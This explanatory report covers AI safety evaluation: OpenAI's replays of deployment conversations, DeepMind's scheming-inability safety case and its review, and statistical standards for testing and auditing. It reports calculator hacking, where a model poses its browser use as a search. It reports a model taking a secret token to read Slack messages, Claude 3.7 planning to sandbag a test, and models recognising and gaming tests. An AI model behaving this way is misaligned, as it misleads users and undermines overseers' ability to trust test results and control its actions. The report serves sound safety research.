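The replay's best result was on tool results, where it predicted almost exactly that the rate would triple. The mistake that added most to its measured error was on false facts, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. The relative miss on calculator hacking was much larger but added less, because false facts are nine times as common. The researchers say they care most about large relative errors, which this measure does not emphasise in rare categories.

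The replay had a smaller relative error than the no-change guess for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The first comparison favours the replay because it includes only behaviours for which the no-change guess was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be.

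OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator but acted as though it had searched for something. A user who saw a search might think the answer came from a source. Researchers class this behaviour as a form of reward hacking.

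Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. When they later ran the automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so a replay could have revealed it before launch without a tester having to think of it first. But this is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

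The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new misalignment. The researchers assume that the audit finds any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence they give for this is calculator hacking. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, the audit is good evidence against new misalignment at or above that rate.

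The audit can find a behaviour even when the replay forecasts its rate poorly. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. The ratio of forecast to real rate is then the product of two ratios:

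(rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ real rate).

Both rates in the first ratio come from replays, so that ratio reflects only the change in conversations. The second ratio compares the rate in a replay with the real rate on the same kind of conversations, so it reflects the imperfect replay. The two errors can partly cancel.

Most of the large errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves users. They have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict how people will behave.

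Changes in use still matter. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during that time, so changes in use may not explain all the variation. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January 2026, six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began, and the researchers now think more recent conversations would have been better.

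OpenAI has since changed how it uses the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the replays experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) instead compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. This comparison is still right if the replay halves both models' rates, but not if it distorts one model's rate more than the other's. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

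The July replays showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. This is only limited reassurance, because the earlier replay missed most of the calculator hacking. OpenAI also could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software too much since making them.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files, running programs and contacting other services. By the time of the replay, the files and services may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets.

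Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could actually run many commands on the copy of the code in an isolated environment. The original record helped it reproduce ordinary problems such as a lost connection. These problems matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

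OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart. In later replays with a newer judge, the rate was somewhat lower, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

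Replaying GPT-5.4 with simulated tools also gave misbehaviour rates close to those in its real coding work. This match is better evidence for the forecasts than fooling a judge. All the tasks came from OpenAI staff, and the researchers used only those for which they could recover the full state of the code. Outside users' tasks may be harder to simulate.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to test Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags (0.06%) for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 flags (0.13%) on the same tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The difference in failure rates is too large to be chance, but detecting it required tens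 of thousands of tasks because the failures were so rare.

### Signs that the model recognises a replay

Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how its behaviour would be graded or monitored.

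| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming, such as sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

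The classifier seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The replay scored close to real use on all three measures and, if anything, slightly lower. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to tool errors, which can prompt a model to consider whether it is being tested and are more common in real use than in a replay without simulated tools.

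The coding replays in September were less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra may suspect a test more often in general, including in real use, or the simulated tools may have revealed that the conversation was a replay. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the original conversations came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this check misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

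### Behaviour too rare to appear

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If people sent a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

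The researchers suggest using importance sampling to replay more of the risky conversations, and point to work on tail forecasts. Neither would help with failures that depend on something the old model couldn't do, because people had no reason to ask it for that.

Hard prompts are therefore still necessary, though they are a poor guide to how common a behaviour will be. For a rare but severe harm, testers mainly need to know whether the model can be made to cause it, and a deliberately chosen prompt can show this immediately. OpenAI still runs both hard-prompt tests and deployment simulations before its releases.

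### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. People contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting forecasts with the real rates. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

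Outsiders usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) included two more models and found a similar rise, from 3.6 to 4.0. Judgments about whether a model had hidden its uncertainty worsened the most.

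Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. WildChat did much worse overall on behaviours connected with tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated auditor that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical. Replies to WildChat prompts might reflect a general tendency that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll think the explanation may equally be that common faults, such as invented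 facts or excessive compliance, largely determine both the WildChat results and Petri's average scores. In that case, testers would learn little about rare, severe failures from the agreement.

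## A safety case built on passed tests: Google DeepMind's argument and its outside review

Test results alone don't establish that a model is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the argument from those results to that conclusion in steps that other people can check. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. They argued that Gemini lacked the abilities it would need to do severe harm by scheming, and did not try to show that it had no such aims.

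### Two abilities and sixteen tests

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument. A scheming model could sabotage the company's code, research or decisions. To do severe harm in any of these ways, it would need both basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment, and the stealth of a highly skilled human. DeepMind sets the bar for stealth that high because it reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. It then claims that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities, which would be enough to rule out severe harm of this kind.

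The evidence came from eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. Each test is a task that requires the ability, so the model's failure is reassuring. In one awareness test, the model must write a long answer, but its settings allow only a short one. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its settings. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more requests by breaking rules. A separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations.

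Google later gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each task. The model solved three of the eleven awareness tasks. Google now counted four stealth tasks, and the model solved one of them. Google concluded that the model still lacked the necessary abilities.

### What the tests covered

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published an assessment that took them about four person-months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but found only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

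Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the model realizing that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other involves finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests.

Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that the number of independent results is slightly higher than three. At most two of the three tasks it solved were outside the configuration group, so it solved at least one of the nine tasks in that group and failed at least six. If the correlation among those nine were 0.5, the correction for prompts that share a template would make them equivalent to 1.8 independent tests, and the whole set equivalent to 3.8. But three is a fair count of the kinds of awareness DeepMind tested, and more tests of the same kinds would not have widened the coverage.

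DeepMind's definition of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information. DeepMind doesn't argue in the safety case that the tests cover all of these. Most of the tests take place in a single session on a Linux computer, so they miss awareness that builds up over several sessions through memory and retrieved documents. A model could also fail a task because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation.

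The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model must hide the evidence of a forbidden action, and in the other it must phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. Failure in the customer support task could equally come from poor planning. In a decision sabotage test, models swayed people without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is, if anything, weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

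The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. Both changes got past ordinary controls without being concealed.

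CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. In both cases, one accepted change was enough to cause large losses, which weakens the claim that a model would need to evade skilled overseers for a long time. Both were accidents, though, so they don't show how often oversight would stop a deliberate saboteur.

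The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, and they say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field.

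### DeepMind's position

DeepMind had itself published several of these doubts, including that a model might underperform on purpose. It clarified its main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers say DeepMind intended the claim to be broad because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming.

Google describes this way of assessing misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, but it has still relied on the argument. When outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances, Google answered that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

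Ten days before the date of the review, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gave the two abilities a more formal role. If a model has enough of both that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk. The assessment may cover the model's tendencies and the company's defences, and must consider high-risk uses inside Google. This answers part of the criticism, since the argument no longer ends when a model gains the abilities. But Google deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, so a falsely reassuring test result could prevent the fuller assessment.

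### Why 1,000 passes may show nothing

Inability arguments depend on a model doing its best in tests, and arguments from good behaviour depend on it acting in tests as it would in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of a coding assistant to show how much the second assumption matters.

Suppose a company thinks its assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not. It runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if all the code it writes is secure, and then uses it 10,000 times. Assume first that a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code at random 1% of the time. It would pass every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Passing all the tests therefore cuts the odds that the assistant is misaligned from even to about 1 in 23,000.

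Now suppose the assistant can choose when to misbehave and gains only from vulnerable code in real use. If it can always tell tests from real use, it writes secure code in every test and vulnerable code afterwards. Aligned and misaligned assistants are then equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

If the assistant can't tell tests from use at all, it must misbehave at the same rate in both. Let that rate be p and the number of tests N. Its expected gain is proportional to

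(1 − p)ᴺ × p,

the probability of passing every test multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour afterwards. This is highest when p = 1/(N + 1), or about 1 in 1,000 here. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it does, writes vulnerable code about ten times in 10,000 uses. Running ten times as many tests would leave its chance of passing at about 37%, because it would misbehave a tenth as often. The extra tests would limit the harm without making detection more likely.

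In practice, an assistant may only occasionally be able to tell whether it is being tested. Suppose 1% of real uses contain a clue that never appears in a test, such as a file too large for anyone to have faked. An assistant that misbehaves only when it sees the clue passes every test and still writes vulnerable code about 100 times. In this model, waiting for the clue is its best strategy if the clue appears in more than about one in 1,000 real uses. If clues appear mostly in tests instead, the absence of a clue suggests real use, which gives the assistant a reason to misbehave when it sees none. Tests without a clue can then catch it.

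| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Vulnerable outputs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from use, and chooses the best rate | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Misbehaves only on a clue found in 1% of real uses | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Always tells tests from use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

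Kovařík and colleagues present these as illustrations, and warn against treating conclusions about the simplified game as conclusions about real systems. For example, the game assumes that testers recognise every piece of vulnerable code, so an assistant that could pass off deliberate flaws as honest mistakes would do better than the table suggests. The calculations also don't require a model to have desires or consciousness. Volkswagen's diesel cars had neither, but their software switched to a cleaner mode when it detected an emissions test.

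### Evidence on evaluation awareness

Current models sometimes recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which was given a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent the model's release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to get some answers wrong to stay below the 50% limit. It then wrote that this seemed to be a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct answers, so a tester who saw only the answers would not have known about the first plan.

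Google used an automated search to look for deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, in Gemini 3 Pro's tests, and staff also read some transcripts. They found several subtle signs that the model knew it was in an artificial environment, but no sandbagging. This is some evidence against the simplest kind of sandbagging, in which a model writes down its plan. It is weaker evidence against a model underperforming without saying so, as models in the UK government exercise were trained to do. The training that restored those models' hidden abilities is a more direct check for sandbagging than reading transcripts.

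Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, an automated auditor built on Petri. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of its simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a version designed for adversarial testing. Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a scenario as a test, but sometimes the recognition led it to misbehave. The measured rate could therefore be lower or higher than the rate in real use.

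How much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results is still disputed, partly because most measurements, including OpenAI's in its replays, count written mentions of being tested. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. Some would wait for more evidence of scheming before redesigning tests. Kovařík and colleagues reply that successful scheming might go unnoticed and that remedies take time to develop. Others expect that developers will be able to make tests indistinguishable from use, or detect scheming from a model's internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown either method to work on more advanced models, though they accept that internal activity may be harder to fake than answers. Still others object that tests will become useless for much more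 capable systems and that improving them creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive.

### Recording specific doubts

Motivated reasoning means accepting weaker evidence for a conclusion because one wants it to be true. A developer that writes its own safety case is at risk of this. It has more freedom than Wason's students had with their number sets, because it chooses the claim, the tests and the pass mark. According to the reviewers, DeepMind described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" in its paper. If a developer sets its thresholds before seeing the results, it can't choose them to fit those results.

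None of this shows that DeepMind's staff engaged in motivated reasoning, and publishing their own doubts is evidence against it. But the reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the risks these doubts left open nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends a stricter procedure, in which critics from inside and outside the company look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail. They attach each defeater to the step it threatens. The developer must then refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. For the step "Gemini failed the stealth tests, so it lacks stealth", one defeater is that Gemini may have failed deliberately. The developer could respond by training a copy of the model to succeed at the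 tasks and checking how quickly its scores rise.

When every part of an argument must hold, small doubts about each part add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks in which this was true. To have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 70%. These figures assume that the parts are independent.

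DeepMind needs Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, so confidence in the conclusion can be higher than confidence in either part. If the two parts were independent, 80% confidence that Gemini lacked stealth and 80% confidence that it lacked situational awareness would give 96% confidence that it lacked at least one. But they are not independent, because sandbagging could explain both sets of results. If there were a 10% chance that it did, the tests could support the conclusion in at most 90% of cases, however many tests DeepMind added.

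The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. Each formed a view alone before the group discussed it. Critics with that goal can also overreach, as the Knight Capital example suggests, so the developer needs a chance to respond, and the critics need to reply. This review went through only one round.

### A test for the absence of an ability

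A developer that claims an ability is absent can at least state how rare it means. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim as a one-sided test. The tester picks a threshold p₀, such as success on 1% of attempts, and starts from the assumption that the model's true success rate is at least that high. The data must then be strong enough to reject the assumption. If the model succeeds k times in n independent attempts, the tester can reject it with 95% confidence when

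Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts from n. The left side is the chance of seeing so few successes if the true rate were exactly p₀. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound.

The next table uses a threshold of 1%. Its last column shows how often a model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 would meet the standard.

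| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% rate meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

A tester who allows no successes needs the fewest attempts, but would wrongly deny this model clearance about a quarter of the time. The tester has to choose the row before testing. Extending a test from 299 attempts to 473 because the model succeeded once would give the model a second chance to pass, which the 5% error rate doesn't account for.

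By the same formula, a model that fails all of Google's 50 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 5.8%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 about 60% of the time. A 1% success rate matters little if overseers notice the first failed attempt and stop the model, but it matters a great deal if the model can keep trying.

Claiming that several abilities are absent takes more attempts per ability. If a tester wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of eleven abilities absent, one standard correction divides the 5% by eleven. The tester then needs 537 attempts without a success for each ability, instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version, which stops once the evidence is strong enough. It needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. They applied these standards to published evaluations and found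 that several widely cited ones had too little data to support their claims of absence.

A single harmful output means something different for a claim about how often a model fails than for a claim about whether it can fail. Kaur considers 520 tests with one harmful output. This result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by nearly seven to one, because the lower rate predicts about three harmful outputs and the higher one about five. But the one output also proves that the model can produce the harm, however many other tests are clean.

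### Auditing as a series of bets

Auditors often choose cases as they go, following up on whatever looks suspicious and stopping when they think they have seen enough. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it invalidates an ordinary 5% error rate, which holds only for a single test on a sample chosen by a rule fixed in advance. An auditor who runs separate tests at the 5% level on ten groups of inputs has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if the system is sound on all ten. An auditor who recalculates the result after every case and continues until it is significant will eventually get a false alarm even if the system is sound.

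Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the ordinary test with a running bet. The hypothesis is that the system scores at least a target q, on average, in every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use. The auditor bets against it with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each test, the auditor picks a group that might be below the target, and then draws a case from that group at random. The result multiplies the stake by

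probability of the result if accuracy is q − δ ÷ probability of the result if accuracy is q,

where δ is how far below the target the auditor bets that the group is.

Suppose the target accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. The auditor begins with legal questions, then switches to medical ones.

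| Test | Group | Answer | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal | Right | 0.67 |
| 2 | Legal | Right | 0.44 |
| 3 | Medical | Wrong | 1.78 |
| 4 | Medical | Right | 1.19 |
| 5 | Medical | Wrong | 4.74 |
| 6 | Medical | Wrong | 18.96 |
| 7 | Medical | Right | 12.64 |
| 8 | Medical | Wrong | 50.57 |

For a 5% error rate, the auditor rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The stake was just short of 20 after the sixth test and reached it at the eighth. In an ordinary test, collecting more data because of a near miss would be a form of cheating, but here the auditor may continue.

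This works because no bet is favourable if the hypothesis is true. At exactly 90% accuracy, each bet multiplies the stake by an average of 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, and at higher accuracy by less than 1. This holds whichever group the auditor picks next and whatever happened before, so the expected stake never exceeds 1, whenever the auditor stops. The stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because if the chance were higher, an auditor who stopped there would have an expected stake above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

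The fixed guess of 60% can make poor use of the evidence if the true accuracy is far from it. Zhou and colleagues' best version updates the guess as results arrive, and divides the stake among bets that start at different times, since an auditor may need a while to find a weak group. They tried it on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With a target of 83%, the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and detected the problem with fewer notes than auditors that followed a preset plan. In a separate experiment with planted weaknesses, an auditor given their location needed as few as 15 to 25 cases.

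The method can also pass a system, by rejecting the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a weak group within a set budget of tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that an auditor can't usefully reject this hypothesis before using up the budget. Even then, a pass shows that the system is sound only if the auditor is good enough to find any weak group that exists. In their experiments, auditors with preset plans often passed systems that had a planted weakness. Those passes were correct that the auditor's strategy would not find a weak group within the budget, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the system had none.

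### Limits of both standards

A model that recognises tests defeats the one-sided test. If it deliberately fails 299 attempts, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%, but that bound holds only for its behaviour in tests. The bet is more reliable when it finds a fault, because the bad answers are real, but a clean audit of such a model is still uninformative.

The adaptive audit, as Zhou and colleagues ran it, also misses very rare failures because they considered only groups that make up at least 5% of use. Suppose a system fails on 10% of an unusual 0.1% of its inputs. Even a 5% group that contains all of those inputs has a failure rate of only 0.2%, so it meets any accuracy target up to 99.8%. An auditor can set a lower minimum share, but then has to find a much smaller group. The guarantee also requires cases drawn at random from a group, so it doesn't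 cover prompts that a tester writes by hand to cause a failure.

Neither standard establishes how far the results extend beyond the tasks or groups tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The one-sided test sets a limit only for particular tasks, tools and prompts, and a better prompt might raise the success rate. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a claim about the whole family. When the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how much the environments differ. To use such a result, a developer must first say which environments its claim covers. If DeepMind ran each of its eleven awareness tests 537 times, it would still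 learn almost nothing about awareness that builds up over several sessions.
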